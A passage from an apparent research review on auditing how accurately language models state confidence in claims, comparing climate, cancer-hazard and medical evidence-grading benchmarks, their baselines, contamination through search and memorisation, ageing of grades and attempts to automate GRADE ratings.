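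Both papers report that models overstate the confidence of statements labelled low and medium. A random guesser would do this too, because if low counts as 0 and very high as 3, random answers average 1.5, which is above both low and medium. The average error across all statements is better evidence of overclaiming. In the 2025 paper, it was positive for every model except Llama 3 8B, and reached +0.44 levels for Llama 3 70B. But these averages aren't very stable. GPT-4's was +0.04 in the 2023 paper and +0.20 in the 2025 one, although both used the same test set.

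The 2025 paper mainly claims that too much reasoning makes models worse at this task. The researchers varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% at the best setting, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% again with the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the best and worst of many settings will differ partly by luck. The results suggest that extra reasoning brings little benefit when the model has no evidence to reason about, but they are weaker support for the claim that it does lasting harm.

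### Supplying the IPCC's evidence

Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, gave models the evidence as well. Lu took 612 conclusions from the sixth assessment, hid their confidence levels and paired each with the paragraphs leading up to it in the report. The models could choose only low, medium or high, because too few conclusions had the other labels.

| Model | Accuracy with the evidence | Accuracy with only the conclusion and its place in the report |
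|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

Always answering "high" would be correct for about 55% of the conclusions. Without the evidence, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini beat this by only two or three percentage points. Their macro-F1 scores, which give each label equal weight, were 0.54 and 0.60, compared with 0.24 for always answering "high", so the models were not just giving that answer every time.

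The evidence helped every model, and the two reasoning models used it better than GPT-4o. This is consistent with the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since reasoning may help when there is evidence to weigh. But the models did not have to assess the original studies, because the paragraphs were the IPCC authors' own summaries, which often indicate how good the evidence is. In one passage, for example, the IPCC authors note that climate models reproduce the frequency of a polar weather event on average but with widely varying biases. A model can infer a confidence level much more easily from such remarks than from the original papers.

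Lu also asked the models to write their own conclusions from the evidence, and had GPT-4o rate whether the confidence they expressed was appropriate. The average ratings were between 4.87 and 4.98 on a scale that normally ends at 5. The same models had chosen the wrong label for at least a third of the conclusions, so GPT-4o was probably lenient. An auditor who relied on such a judge to find overclaiming in ordinary prose would find almost none.

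### Cancer hazards

Lacombe and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,053 agents that IARC has classified since 1971. Without reasoning, it chose the right group for 66.9% of them. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the researchers turned reasoning on and was 62.2% at the maximum setting. Because the test included so many agents, this drop is less likely to be due to chance than the changes on the climate test. The model also became more likely to place agents in too high a group.

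The score is higher than on ClimateX, but the task is different. IARC publishes its classifications as a list, and news reports and reference works repeat the better-known ones. A model that has memorized that processed meat is in Group 1 can answer correctly without any information about the studies. It may do worse on obscure industrial chemicals, but a single accuracy figure for all agents would not reveal this. Because the researchers put the former Group 4 at the bottom of their scale, some of the errors they count as overconfidence may not be overclaims.

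### Better judgement or finding the label

On ClimateX, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 41 points, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models need better access to evidence more than they need more reasoning. But the models may have found the answers in the search results. The test statements come almost word for word from IPCC reports, which are free online and print the confidence level in brackets at the end of the sentence. The researchers don't describe any step to exclude those reports, or the many pages that quote them, from the search.

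The score is suspiciously high. If IPCC labels are about as noisy as medical grades, even a perfect judge who weighed the evidence from scratch would disagree with them more than 11% of the time.

Wang and Chen ran an experiment that separates the source of the answer from other relevant research. They took 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered incorrectly and tried again with different material in the prompt:

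| Material supplied | Share of wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The Cochrane abstract behind the question | 79% |
| Up to three other abstracts from a PubMed search | 23% |
| An unrelated abstract | 10% |

An unrelated abstract cannot have informed the model, so the 10% probably reflects variation in its answers between attempts. If so, related research corrected only about 13% of errors. The model answered "yes", "no" or "no evidence" rather than giving grades, but a search for an IPCC confidence level could easily work the same way. The model would have to judge for itself only if it couldn't reach the report and copy the label.

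Most users who ask about a finding that the IPCC has assessed would want a model to find the official confidence level and report it accurately. But an auditor cannot infer from the 89% accuracy how the model would handle a claim that no panel has graded. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with IPCC reports and pages that quote them blocked, and recording which pages the model opens. If accuracy stayed near 89%, the model would be judging the evidence well. If it fell to around 49%, the model probably looked up the labels in the original test.

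### Labels in the training data

A model does not need to search if it learned the labelled sentence in training. The 2023 climate test offers some evidence of this. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, after the IPCC had published its volume on physical science but before it published the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions. For each step up in the experts' label, the model's average answer rose by 0.37 levels on the earlier volume and by 0.18 levels on the later two.

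Lacombe and colleagues think this strongly suggests recall, but they acknowledge that the volumes also cover different subjects. Models may have seen more writing about physical climate science in general. The labels in the physical science volume may also be easier to predict, since the physical scientists in Kause's survey reported following the IPCC's guidance more consistently than the social scientists did.

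GPT-5 answered 59% of medical questions correctly when the review behind the question had rarely been cited, and 79% when it had more than 100 citations. Wang and Chen found no steady trend in accuracy with the review's age, so the extra time older reviews have had to collect citations doesn't fully explain the difference. Models seem to know famous findings better. An auditor who tests only well-known claims would therefore overestimate a model's accuracy on obscure ones.

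Recall doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. When Polzak and colleagues withheld the studies, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on MedEvidence fell from 62.4% to 32.4%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 56.4% to 42.8%. The models had evidently not memorised most of the conclusions and needed the studies to reach them. The drop Lu found without the evidence is harder to interpret, because the supporting paragraphs come directly from the IPCC report and may help a model recall how the passage ends as well as inform it. Lu accepts that the experiment cannot rule out memorisation.

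The cleanest remedy is to use grades published after a model's training data ends. The IPCC's seventh assessment will provide a large new set of grades, although some of its findings will repeat old ones and their labels. Until then, auditors can at least report separate scores for claims published before and after the training cutoff, comparing claims on the same subject.

### Where the tests agree and why their scores cannot be compared

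Across the tests, models did better when researchers gave them the relevant evidence. This was true of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o. Models also seem to have the most trouble where experts are unsure. Models tested on MedEvidence tended to avoid the answer "uncertain effect", GPT-5 made errors with the "no evidence" label, and most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on heart guidelines involved recommendations based on limited data.

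In both medicine and climate science, a small classifier trained on labelled text predicted the labels better than larger models or their activations did. A high score can therefore come from learning a source's writing style and the labels it uses most often.

There is also some evidence of overclaiming. Most models rated IPCC statements slightly too high, and GPT-4o-mini graded expert opinion generously. But the size of the problem is unclear, and it varies widely between models.

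Comparing the scores across tests would be a mistake:

| Test | What the model reads | Number of possible answers | Score without any judgement | Best score without search or worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEvidence | Question and studies | 5 | 20% (guessing) | 62.4% |
| Answers from Cochrane abstracts | Question | 3 | 60.6% (always "yes") | 67.8% |
| Evidence quality from Cochrane abstracts | Question | 5 | 20% (guessing) | 38.8% |
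| Grades from open models | Claim | 4 | 48.5% (always "low") | 38.8% |
| ClimateX | Statement | 4 | 25% (guessing) | 48.7% |
| IPCC conclusions with evidence | Conclusion and evidence | 3 | 55% (always "high") | 66% |
| IARC groups | Agent | 5 | 20% (guessing) | 66.9% |

The 67.8% on Cochrane questions is only seven points above the score for always saying yes, though it is higher than the 62.4% on MedEvidence. Results in the rows with a 20% or 25% baseline may also look better than they should, because they are compared with guessing, which is a weaker baseline than always choosing the most common answer.

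The tests also use different models. GPT-4o appears in both climate tests, scoring 44% on ClimateX and 58% in Lu's test when given the IPCC's evidence. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different statements and Lu's had three options instead of four. Within Lu's test, the evidence raised GPT-4o's score by 17 points. None of the models in these tests is newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the results don't directly measure later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which may use evidence better.

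Apart from Lu's summaries, models gave a label or a number in every test, so the scores do not measure how certain a model sounds in its ordinary answers.

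## Which claims have a grade, and how grades age

An auditor can use expert grades only for claims that a panel or review team has chosen to grade. In medicine, these are mostly claims about a treatment's effect on one outcome, and many reviewers don't grade even those. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty of evidence assessment in high‐impact medical journals*, checked 1,023 systematic reviews published in leading general medical journals between 2013 and early 2024. Only 34% of the review teams had assessed the certainty of the evidence, though the share rose from 12.5% in 2014 to 54% in 2022.

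Of the 346 reviews with an assessment, 85% dealt with interventions or exposures, 16% with diagnosis and 5.5% with prognosis (some covered more than one). Cardiology reviews made up 14%. Grading is much rarer in public health, where *Characteristics of the sources, evaluation, and grading of the certainty of evidence* (2023) found it in 20 reviews, or 6.6% of the sample.

*Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) adapts GRADE to rate estimates of how often something happens in a broad group of patients. In this version, observational evidence starts at high certainty. For example, high-certainty evidence might show that 5% of people with a certain heart condition have a stroke within a year. An AI claim that a particular user's risk is 5% goes beyond that evidence, because the user's age and other illnesses may put the risk well above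 or below the average.

Even carefully graded reviews leave some outcomes without a grade. *Patient-important outcomes in systematic reviews* (2018) found that 12% of the 1,414 outcomes listed in 290 Cochrane reviews had no grade because no trial had reported them. *Exploring evidence gaps in clinical trials in thermal burns care* (2025) found that 22% of 207 outcomes had none, usually for the same reason. Harms are especially likely to be missing. Howick, Koletsi and Ioannidis, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (2022), report that reviewers had measured harms for only 37% of the treatments they examined.

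An audit should include outcomes that no trial has measured. If no trial has measured whether a burn dressing causes infections, a model's flat assertion that the dressing doesn't cause them is an overclaim, even if it turns out to be true. The auditor can give such outcomes a separate label, "no evidence", as long as the reviewers looked for trials and found none.

### Claims that nobody grades

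Panels seldom grade explanations of how something works. Guideline panels have graded the evidence that beta-blockers help heart attack survivors, but not the explanation that the drugs guard against fatal rhythm disturbances. IARC's experts do judge mechanistic evidence, but only to decide whether an agent causes cancer.

History, law and current events have nothing like GRADE. Fact-checkers rate some political claims, but mostly on whether they are true, not on how strongly the evidence supports them. Intelligence agencies attach confidence levels to their judgements but publish few of them. A lawyer can look up what a statute says, but nobody publishes grades for the arguments about how a court will apply it.

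Software is easier to audit, because an auditor can test many claims about code by running it. Advice about one person's case is harder to audit than any of these. Even if every relevant treatment effect had a grade, a doctor would still have to judge how far the evidence applies to the patient, because the panels that grade evidence don't assess individual patients.

Some other fields do have public ratings. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, covers about 30 teaching approaches. It awards each up to five padlocks for how secure the evidence is, and separately estimates how much pupils gain. Conservation Evidence, a project based at the University of Cambridge, has expert panels score well over a thousand conservation actions for effectiveness, certainty and harms. In the United States, the National Institute of Justice's CrimeSolutions website gives several hundred crime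 prevention programmes labels such as "effective", "promising" and "no effects".

The padlock ratings and the conservation certainty scores are closest to GRADE. The CrimeSolutions labels have the same problem as the USPSTF's letter grades because they combine the size of an effect with the strength of the evidence. There are also too few education ratings for a precise score, since a test with 30 claims can have a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

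### Mostly low in medicine

Existing grades are very unevenly distributed. Varrio, De Luca and Kuitunen (2025), in *Evidence certainty in neonatology*, collected every grade from the summary tables of 49 Cochrane reviews on newborns, all published between January 2022 and May 2024. Of 443 outcomes, reviewers had graded 8 high, 89 moderate, 195 low and 151 very low. A model that always answered "low" would therefore match 44% of these grades.

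The eight high grades cover an odd mix of findings, including that dextrose gel prevents low blood sugar and that music slightly lowers a premature baby's heart rate. Four of the eight found no clear difference. One of those four concerns ibuprofen and a serious bowel disease, with a confidence interval that runs from 69% fewer cases to 40% more. Under Core GRADE, raters would normally lower the certainty for so wide an interval, unless they thought even its extremes made no important difference in absolute terms. If the raters graded this outcome too generously, a model that correctly answered "moderate" would be marked wrong. With only eight such items, one mark changes the score on high-certainty claims by 12.5 points.

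High grades are similarly scarce in other specialties. *GRADE Use in Evidence Syntheses Published in High-Impact-Factor Gynecology and Obstetrics Journals* (2023) and *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses* (2022), which covers urology and nephrology, each give the distribution of grades for hundreds of outcomes. The table compares them with the other collections and leaves out ungraded outcomes.

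| Collection | Graded outcomes | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Score for always giving the commonest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn babies | 443 | 34% | 44% | 20% | 2% | 44% |
| Cochrane reviews in general | about 1,210 | 20% | 33% | 33% | 14% | 33% |
| Gynaecology and obstetrics | 946 | 42% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 42% |
| Urology and nephrology | 811 | 33% | 32% | 25% | 10% | 33% |
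| Public health | 111 | 41% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 41% |
| Burns | 162 | 62% | 25% | 9% | 4% | 62% |

The share of high grades also depends on which results researchers count. *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor* (2023) reports 26 high-certainty results among 986 meta-analyses in 59 Cochrane reviews, or 2.6%, compared with 14% in the table. The 14% comes from the reviews' summary tables, which list the main outcomes. The 986 meta-analyses probably include many minor results that the reviewers never graded.

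A model can raise its score further by using only the study design and one rule of GRADE, without any medical knowledge. In the urology and nephrology reviews, a model that answered "low" for evidence from randomised trials and "very low" for evidence from non-randomised studies would be right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for the best constant answer.

### Mostly high in climate science

Climate labels, by contrast, skew toward high confidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses 770 claims from the fourth and fifth US National Climate Assessments. The assessments label 172 of these claims very high confidence, 415 high, 170 medium and only 13 low. A model that always answered "high" would be correct 54% of the time.

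According to *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, the online description of the ClimateX dataset, a search of the three main volumes of the sixth assessment found no sentence that ended in "very low confidence", the IPCC's lowest level. An auditor therefore can't use statements from these volumes to test how a model handles the weakest claims in climate science.

The ClimateX test contains 50 statements labelled low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. A model that always answered "medium" or always answered "high" would score 33%, so that is the right baseline, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. Two small Gemma models scored 33.4% and 33.9%, which is no real improvement on a constant answer. GPT-4 did better overall, but Lacombe and colleagues report that it recognised only 2 of the 50 low-confidence statements without examples and 5 with them.

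Low-confidence statements seem to be even rarer in the reports than in the test. When Lacombe and colleagues trained their RoBERTa classifier on the remaining statements, they had to repeat those labelled low and very high to match the mix of labels in the test.

### Constant answers that look well calibrated

A model that always gives the same answer can also pass a check for overclaiming. The grades in the neonatal reviews average 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 3, so a model that always answers "low" (1) has a mean signed error of only +0.10 levels. A model that always answers "high" to the 770 US climate claims has a mean signed error of +0.03.

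Pooling the two collections can inflate kappa. Suppose an auditor treats grades with the same name as equivalent, and a model answers "low" to every medical claim and "high" to every climate claim. The model would be right 50% of the time and have a kappa of 0.31, although its kappa within each collection would be zero. The pooled kappa would reflect only that climate panels use higher labels than neonatal reviewers do. Scoring each collection separately avoids this.

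Within a collection, the auditor can calculate accuracy for each grade and average the four results, so giving every claim the same grade scores 25%. Choosing equal numbers of claims at each grade has the same effect, but high grades are scarce. At the neonatal rate, an auditor would need about 5,500 graded outcomes to find 100 high ones. The few found may also be closely related. All six high grades in the burns collection came from one review of beta-blockers in critically ill patients, so a model could get all six right from that review alone.

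### How quickly grades go out of date

A grade covers the studies that reviewers had found by a certain date, while a model may have learned about studies published long after that date. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) gives the dates by which a journal had to accept a study for it to be assessed: 31 January 2021 for the volume on physical science, 1 September for impacts and 11 October for cutting emissions.

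Governments have not decided when the next volumes will appear. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, Bomzan (2026) lists four proposed timetables, with dates from April 2028 to July 2029. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the resumed meeting in early December put off the decision again. Under any of the four timetables, the evidence behind the present labels will be about seven or eight years old when new ones replace them.

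However, old evidence is not necessarily misleading. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) followed 362 Cochrane reviews from 1998 to 2002. Reviewers updated 254 of them, and the conclusion changed in only 23 (9%).

The denominator of that 9% includes 117 reviews whose reviewers searched again and found nothing to add. All 23 changes were among the 137 reviews that gained new studies, a rate of 17%. In four of the 23, the reviewers had changed their question or their outcomes, which has little to do with ageing evidence. Nobody knows what an update would have changed in the 108 reviews that were still waiting for one after four years.

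French and colleagues compared the written conclusions of reviews, most of which predate GRADE. Grades may change more often than conclusions do, since a move from "may reduce" to "probably reduces" can leave the advice unchanged. Djulbegovic's team compared more recent Cochrane updates and found that about a quarter of the grades changed, and about twice as many rose as fell.

The grades in an outdated key are therefore slightly too low on average. If each of those changes was by one level, a model that gave the new grade every time would have a mean signed error of +0.09 against the old grades. The auditor would record this as overclaiming, even though the new grades were based on more trials.

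### Climate and security

Confidence can also shift across a whole subject area as research accumulates. In *How Robust is the Evidence on Climate Security?*, Scartozzi (2022) used software to collect statements about security from the IPCC's volumes on climate impacts. The number rose from 81 in the fifth assessment to 358 in the sixth, and their confidence levels drifted slightly towards medium. The number of statements about conflict, violence and peace rose from 12 to 148, and the share of these with at least high confidence rose from 33% (4 high, none very high) to 47% (64 high, 5 very high).

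These counts don't show that the IPCC became more confident in the same claims. Most of the later statements had no counterpart in the earlier report, and with only 12 statements to begin with, a few labels make a large difference. Where the IPCC reported only evidence and agreement, Scartozzi converted these into a confidence level using a fixed scheme that the IPCC's guidance doesn't provide.

Individual claims are hard to follow from one report to the next. The fifth assessment expressed medium confidence that climate change can indirectly raise the risk of civil war by worsening poverty and economic shocks. The sixth expressed high confidence that climate hazards have been a contributing factor in violent conflict. The second claim is more modest, because a drought can contribute to a conflict that would have happened anyway, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that confidence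 in the first claim rose. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, had a similar problem comparing the two assessments' summaries of physical science. It had to leave out statements with no equivalent in the earlier summary, such as the finding that marine heatwaves will become more frequent.

An auditor who updates a key therefore has to match the claims one by one. If the auditor raised every old label on conflict by one level because confidence in the subject has grown, this would introduce new errors.

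### Dated labels and living reviews

The simplest precaution is to store the date of the literature search with each grade. The publication date is a poor substitute because it can be much later. The IPCC, for example, released its physical science volume more than six months after the cutoff for studies. When a model's answer conflicts with a grade, the auditor can then look for trials published after the search. If there are none, the grade's age does not justify the conflict. If there is a large new trial, the auditor should set the claim aside or have someone grade it again.

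Asking the model to describe the evidence as of the search date works only if it can date each study correctly and exclude all later information. A wrong answer might then result from errors in dating studies rather than errors in judging the evidence.

Living reviews reduce this problem because researchers repeat the search at short intervals, sometimes every month, and revise the results when important studies appear. The World Health Organization ran its covid-19 treatment guideline this way, so its panel could reverse its advice on antibody drugs after omicron arrived.

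Few questions justify this much work, and updates to a living review stop when its authors run out of money or interest. French and colleagues also warn that updating too often can introduce errors. Trials with positive results tend to be published sooner than others, so an early update may exaggerate a benefit. Repeating significance tests also increases the chance of a false positive.

Another drawback of a living key for an auditor is that it changes between tests. If a model scores 60% in March and 64% in September, the model may have improved or the grades may have changed. The auditor can separate the two effects by saving a dated copy of the key and scoring both versions of the model against it.

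### From graded claims to the rest

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims in answers to users, and an auditor finds a matching grade for 200. The model overclaims on 20 of those, or 10%. If the auditor knows nothing about the other 800, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. Reporting 10% for the model as a whole assumes that it overclaims at the same rate on graded and ungraded claims.

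A model's accuracy on graded claims may well not carry over to ungraded ones. GPT-5 answered questions from rarely cited reviews less accurately than questions from famous ones, and many ungraded medical claims concern treatments that have attracted even less attention. But a model that can run code may be more reliable about software than about medicine.

The mix of grades also affects which models score well. Most graded medical claims have weak support, so a model that adds "may" to everything will do fairly well on them. The same habit would be a fault in answers about history or law, where many claims are thoroughly documented. An audit based only on Cochrane reviews could therefore favour a model that hedges even on well-documented facts, such as the year the Second World War ended.

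The best way to support a broader conclusion is to have experts grade a random sample of the ungraded claims, although this is slow and expensive. With a sample of 100 claims and an overclaiming rate near 10%, the margin of error would be about six points, which is far better than a range of 80 points. Experts could grade claims about a new supplement or a teaching method by adapting an existing framework. For a prediction about a court case, they would first have to agree on what a grade means. Until they do, the auditor should report how many such claims the score leaves out.

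## Whether grading can be automated

To grade a claim that no panel has covered, an auditor must either pay experts or rely on software. Experienced reviewers need about half an hour to grade one outcome, and they can start only after someone has found and appraised the studies. A full systematic review can take 1,000 hours, according to Šuster and colleagues. Appraising the studies is a large part of that work. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) cites survey estimates of 30 to 60 minutes per study. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers judged only the risk of bias in 24 trials and averaged 39.5 and 45.3 minutes per trial.

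### The cost of 385 grades

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how often a model gives the right grade, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of graded claims needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

Here p is the true share of right answers. The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest n. The result is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 claims. At half an hour per claim, one rater needs about 193 hours, and two independent raters need 385 hours in total.

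That estimate applies when the reviews already exist and the auditor wants only one overall accuracy figure. Estimating accuracy separately for each of the four grades takes 385 claims per grade, or 1,540 claims and 770 hours for a single rater. The formula also assumes that the claims are independent. Outcomes from the same review share trials and raters, so an auditor who takes several from each review needs more than 385.

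Auditors can save time by grading fewer claims. A sample of 100 takes 50 hours but leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the auditor is confident that a model overclaims on roughly 10% of claims, a sample of 139 is enough to estimate that rate to within 5 points.

### Applying fixed rules

Some grading tools apply fixed rules to data from the studies. Others are trained on published grades or use a language model to assess the evidence.

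*Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* proposes a rule for distinguishing the two problems by comparing two confidence intervals. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every trial estimates the same effect, so its interval reflects only chance. A random-effects analysis lets the true effect vary between trials, so its interval widens when the trials disagree. Software can count how many decision thresholds each interval crosses. If the random-effects interval crosses more, the main problem is probably inconsistency rather than imprecision.

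This rule would help with cases like the painkiller injections after knee replacement, where a strict rater could count the disagreement between trials twice. Researchers still have to test whether it makes raters more consistent.

*A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules on 374 treatment comparisons from two living network meta-analyses. People first rated each study's risk of bias and indirectness. The software combined these ratings with measures of how much the results varied, then suggested judgements on study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency, and an overall rating. Two raters, who also saw the plotted results, could accept or change the suggestions. Their agreed overall rating matched the software's for all 292 comparisons with a single study and for 96% of the 82 with more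 than one.

The 292 cases with only one study are weak evidence for the software. There was no inconsistency between studies to assess and no mix of sound and flawed studies to weigh, so the rules mostly carried forward ratings that people had already made. The other 82 were a harder test, but the raters saw the suggested answer before they gave their own. The rules also left out imprecision, which depends on the choice of threshold.

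*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports much lower agreement for URSE, a tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE. Its grades matched the published ones for 63.2% of 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. The gap between 96% and 63% does not mean that Kamso's rules are better, because Kamso's raters worked on one project, used the same inputs as the software and started from its suggestions. URSE's grades were compared with those of many separate teams that had chosen their own thresholds and had never seen its output.

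Some of URSE's mismatches must therefore come from errors or differences in the published grades. If 80% of those grades are right, and the tool's errors are independent of the reviewers' and spread evenly over the wrong levels, a 63% match implies that URSE is right about 77% of the time. If 90% of the published grades are right, URSE is right about 69% of the time.

URSE also simplifies GRADE. It judges imprecision by the number of participants, which software can read with 97% accuracy, although GRADE raters mainly look at whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold. URSE's accuracy was lowest on risk of bias, at 73%. Its developers advise against full automation because GRADE depends on judgement and context.

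### Predicting grades from text

Šuster and colleagues trained their 2023 system, EvidenceGRADEr, on Cochrane grades. It reached an F1 score of 0.5 on the four levels, and 0.74 when they merged high with moderate and low with very low. It detected downgrades for risk of bias and imprecision fairly well (0.78 and 0.75), but scored only 0.3 to 0.4 on the other three GRADE domains, largely because reviewers cite them much less often, which left few training examples. Its inputs included a finished review's abstract and conclusions, so it was better suited to checking reviewers' grades than to grading claims that nobody had reviewed.

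Language models grade evidence badly from memory. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5 matched the key 39% of the time. But models can also read the trials themselves. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents search for studies, extract data and apply GRADE, while experts settle disputed points. The paper tests it on 12 sets of questions from eye-care guidelines by NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. With expert help, the system matched 86.1% of NICE's certainty ratings. A fully automated version, which used a single GPT-4.1 agent at each step, matched 68.8%.

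Automation saved a lot of time. Grading a set of outcomes, 25 on average, took about ten minutes. That is about 25 seconds per outcome, including 12 seconds of an expert's time. Experts mainly reviewed outcomes that two agents had graded differently.

The 17-point difference may not be due to the experts alone, because the automated version also lacked the second agent and the software that compared the two. Both figures may also overstate how well the system would perform in a real run, where mistakes in one step would affect the next. Lin and colleagues prevented this by testing each step separately with NICE's own materials. The automated version's search and screening kept only 80% of the studies that NICE had included, and a grade that leaves out a fifth of the studies can easily be wrong.

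### Why risk of bias is hard to automate

GUIDE's agreement with NICE on risk of bias fell from 83% to 70% without expert help. Rule-based tools also depend on expert judgement, because someone has to rate each trial before the rules can combine the ratings.

Researchers have tested language models on risk-of-bias assessment with two Cochrane tools. With RoB 1, a reviewer rates the risk of several types of bias as low, unclear or high. Its successor, RoB 2, has more detailed questions about a particular result, and its middle category is "some concerns". Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, 2025) gave GPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, 2026) compared o3's ratings of 50 trials with the original reviewers' ratings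 and with those of a new panel that had not seen the originals. Lai, Lin and Liu (*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, 2026) ran o3-mini-high twice on 29 trials. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma 2, on 4,321 human judgements to produce TRoB-1, and had two clinicians use it separately.

The last column of the table is calculated from the distribution of human ratings in each study.

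| Model | What it judged | Match with human ratings | Score for always giving the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Rose and colleagues) | Overall risk, RoB 1 | 51% | 71% (high) |
| o3 against the original reviewers (Gandhi and colleagues) | Overall risk, RoB 2 | 36% | 54% (low, 27 of 50 trials) |
| o3 against the new panel (Gandhi and colleagues) | Overall risk, RoB 2 | 46% | 48% (some concerns) |
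| o3-mini-high (Lai and colleagues) | Each type of bias, low risk or not, RoB 2 | 73% and 76% | 79% (low) |
| TRoB-1 before human checks (Li and colleagues) | Each type of bias, RoB 1 | 73% and 74% | 68% (low) |

Only the specially trained model did better than giving the same grade every time. The other models' grades were still somewhat informative, since GPT-4o's kappa was 0.22 and a constant grade's would be zero, but an auditor could not rely on them to produce an answer key.

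Their errors also went in opposite directions. Of the 53 trials that reviewers considered high-risk, GPT-4o rated 12 as low-risk. o3 rated 34% of its trials high-risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. Grades based on GPT-4o's ratings would tend to be too high and those based on o3's too low, at least by the reviewers' standards.

Those standards are unreliable, however. The two human groups in Gandhi's study gave the same overall rating to only 54% of the trials. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models on 200 trials and found kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 and 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2, where they note that trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the same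 model judgements on the separate types of bias scored an average of 65% against Cochrane's ratings and 74% against those of other reviewers.

In a small test, even a typing error in the reference ratings can change a model's measured accuracy. Lai and colleagues found that a Cochrane review had apparently entered the wrong ratings for one trial. Correcting them raised the model's accuracy on one type of bias from 69% to 72% in the first run but lowered it from 83% to 79% in the second, where the model's answer had happened to match the mistake.

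Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but there is little evidence on this. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1,423 articles on a different checklist. Agreement with human raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 across parts of the checklist, where 1 is perfect, and no model was best on every part.

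Better instructions may help both people and software. In 55 of the 74 disagreements that Lai and colleagues examined, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but interpreted them differently. Van der Kuil and colleagues used such disagreements to find vague items in a checklist for studies that follow people over time. They replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe and split questions that combined two. Agreement between models and experts then improved.

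### GRADErater

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes seven principles for it: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, use of decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The developers took the rules for each GRADE domain from official sources and had GRADE experts validate them. The rules cover comparisons of two treatments and network meta-analyses.

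A first version is online, and the developers are evaluating its rules and interface. They plan to revise it, present it to the Working Group and then seek formal approval, so its output is not yet an official grade. Features based on generative AI are due later. This order suits auditors, because anyone can inspect a rule and work out what grade it will give, which is much harder with a language model.

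Guyatt's group is working on a separate AI tool for reviews that compare two treatments, the kind Core GRADE covers. The Working Group has not endorsed Core GRADE, so the two tools may grade some evidence differently even if both work perfectly.

### What a person must still decide

In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Guyatt lists decisions that a reviewer must specify or check before software can rate the evidence. The reviewer must define the population, intervention, comparator and outcome, and choose a source for the estimate of patients' risk without treatment. The reviewer must also choose the threshold. If the threshold is the minimal important difference, the reviewer has to set a value for every outcome. If it is no effect, the reviewer has to check the plotted results for estimates close to zero.

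Other, more technical decisions include whether to use a fixed-effect or random-effects analysis, how much of the evidence can come from high-risk studies before it loses a level, and which subgroups to examine. For each subgroup analysis, the reviewer should say in advance which group is likely to benefit more. Guyatt wants the software to justify all its key decisions so that someone who understands GRADE deeply can check them.

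An auditor could settle some of these points once for the whole key, for example by always using no effect as the threshold. Software could then grade thousands of claims without anyone choosing a threshold for each one. But the key would cover only claims that a treatment has some effect. Many users want to know whether the effect is large enough to matter, and that is a value judgement that more computing power cannot settle.

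### When models grade models

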